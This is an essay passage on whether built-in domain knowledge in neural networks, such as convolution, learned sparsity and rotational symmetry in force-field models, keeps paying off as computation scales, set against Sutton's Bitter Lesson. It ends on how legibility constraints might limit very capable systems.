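Convolution is a useful test of this distinction. Using the same small filter everywhere makes sense only if nearby pixels are related and an object can appear anywhere in the picture, and both are facts about images. Sutton accepts convolution, which is hard to reconcile with his advice not to build in simple ideas about space or symmetries. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks says people designed convolution to handle objects in different positions. He thinks making a network learn this would be pedantic and take an enormous amount of computation.

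Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, tested whether a general constraint could do the same job. He began with a network in which every neuron in the first layer received every pixel. During training, a program repeatedly pushed all the weights towards zero and deleted those that became small enough. These are the results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs:

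| Shallow network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every neuron receives every pixel | 78.63% |
| The same, with the sparsity penalty | 85.19% |
| Each neuron receives one small patch | 85.86% |
| Convolution | 87.05% |

The sparsity penalty closed 78% of the gap between the original network and the convolutional one. The surviving connections were mostly local, so the network had learned from the data that nearby pixels are related. The penalty would work equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, whereas convolution relies on their arrangement. Shuffling the data is therefore a good way to test whether a constraint contains facts about the domain. By this test, convolution contains such facts, though very broad ones, and sparsity does not.

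OpenAI also used sparsity to make language models more legible. In Neyshabur's experiment, sparsity improved accuracy, so a constraint that can help with legibility doesn't always reduce performance. The experiment was small, though, and he didn't test whether people could follow the resulting network. The network was about as accurate as convolutional networks were in 2013. Its design was also partly based on convolution, because he had derived the layer sizes from a convolutional network.

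Large datasets have since made convolution less important. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) recounts how vision transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge of images, beat an established convolutional design after training on far more data. Researchers later trained the convolutional design with modern methods and got similar accuracy. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) reports that adding spatial knowledge to vision transformers brought only marginal gains for larger models trained on plenty of images, but substantial gains when data was scarce. This fits Sutton's view that built-in knowledge helps most at first.

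Knowledge of physics has remained more useful. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) built a symmetry into some of their force-predicting networks, so that when a molecule is rotated, the predicted forces on its atoms rotate with it. With ten times the computation, error fell by about 28% in the network without the symmetry and by about 60% in the one with the most elaborate version of it. Penalizing the unconstrained network during training for breaking the symmetry did not make it improve any faster with computation.

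In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) also found that networks with built-in symmetry did better at every level of computation they tested, in a task about interacting rigid bodies. But *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that developers of molecular models increasingly relax or drop built-in symmetries, and that some recent work suggests exact symmetry may hinder scaling as data grows.

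Even constraints that state facts about a domain don't always lose to more general methods. One commenter on Brooks's post wrote that the trick is to rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, and that it isn't obvious how to do this. It probably helps that the rotation of forces follows an exact law. A list of useful human concepts is much more likely to exclude something a better system would need.

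General constraints have a different problem, because the amount people can read doesn't grow as computers get faster. If a whole system has to fit on one page, extra computation will eventually stop helping, as it does once a solver has found the best small tree. A constraint on each part would be less restrictive, since a system could keep adding readable parts as computation grew. That would work well if the parts were like encyclopedia articles and badly if they were like XCON's rules. Neither Legg's theorem nor Sutton's remark about complexity settles which kind of parts a very capable system would have.
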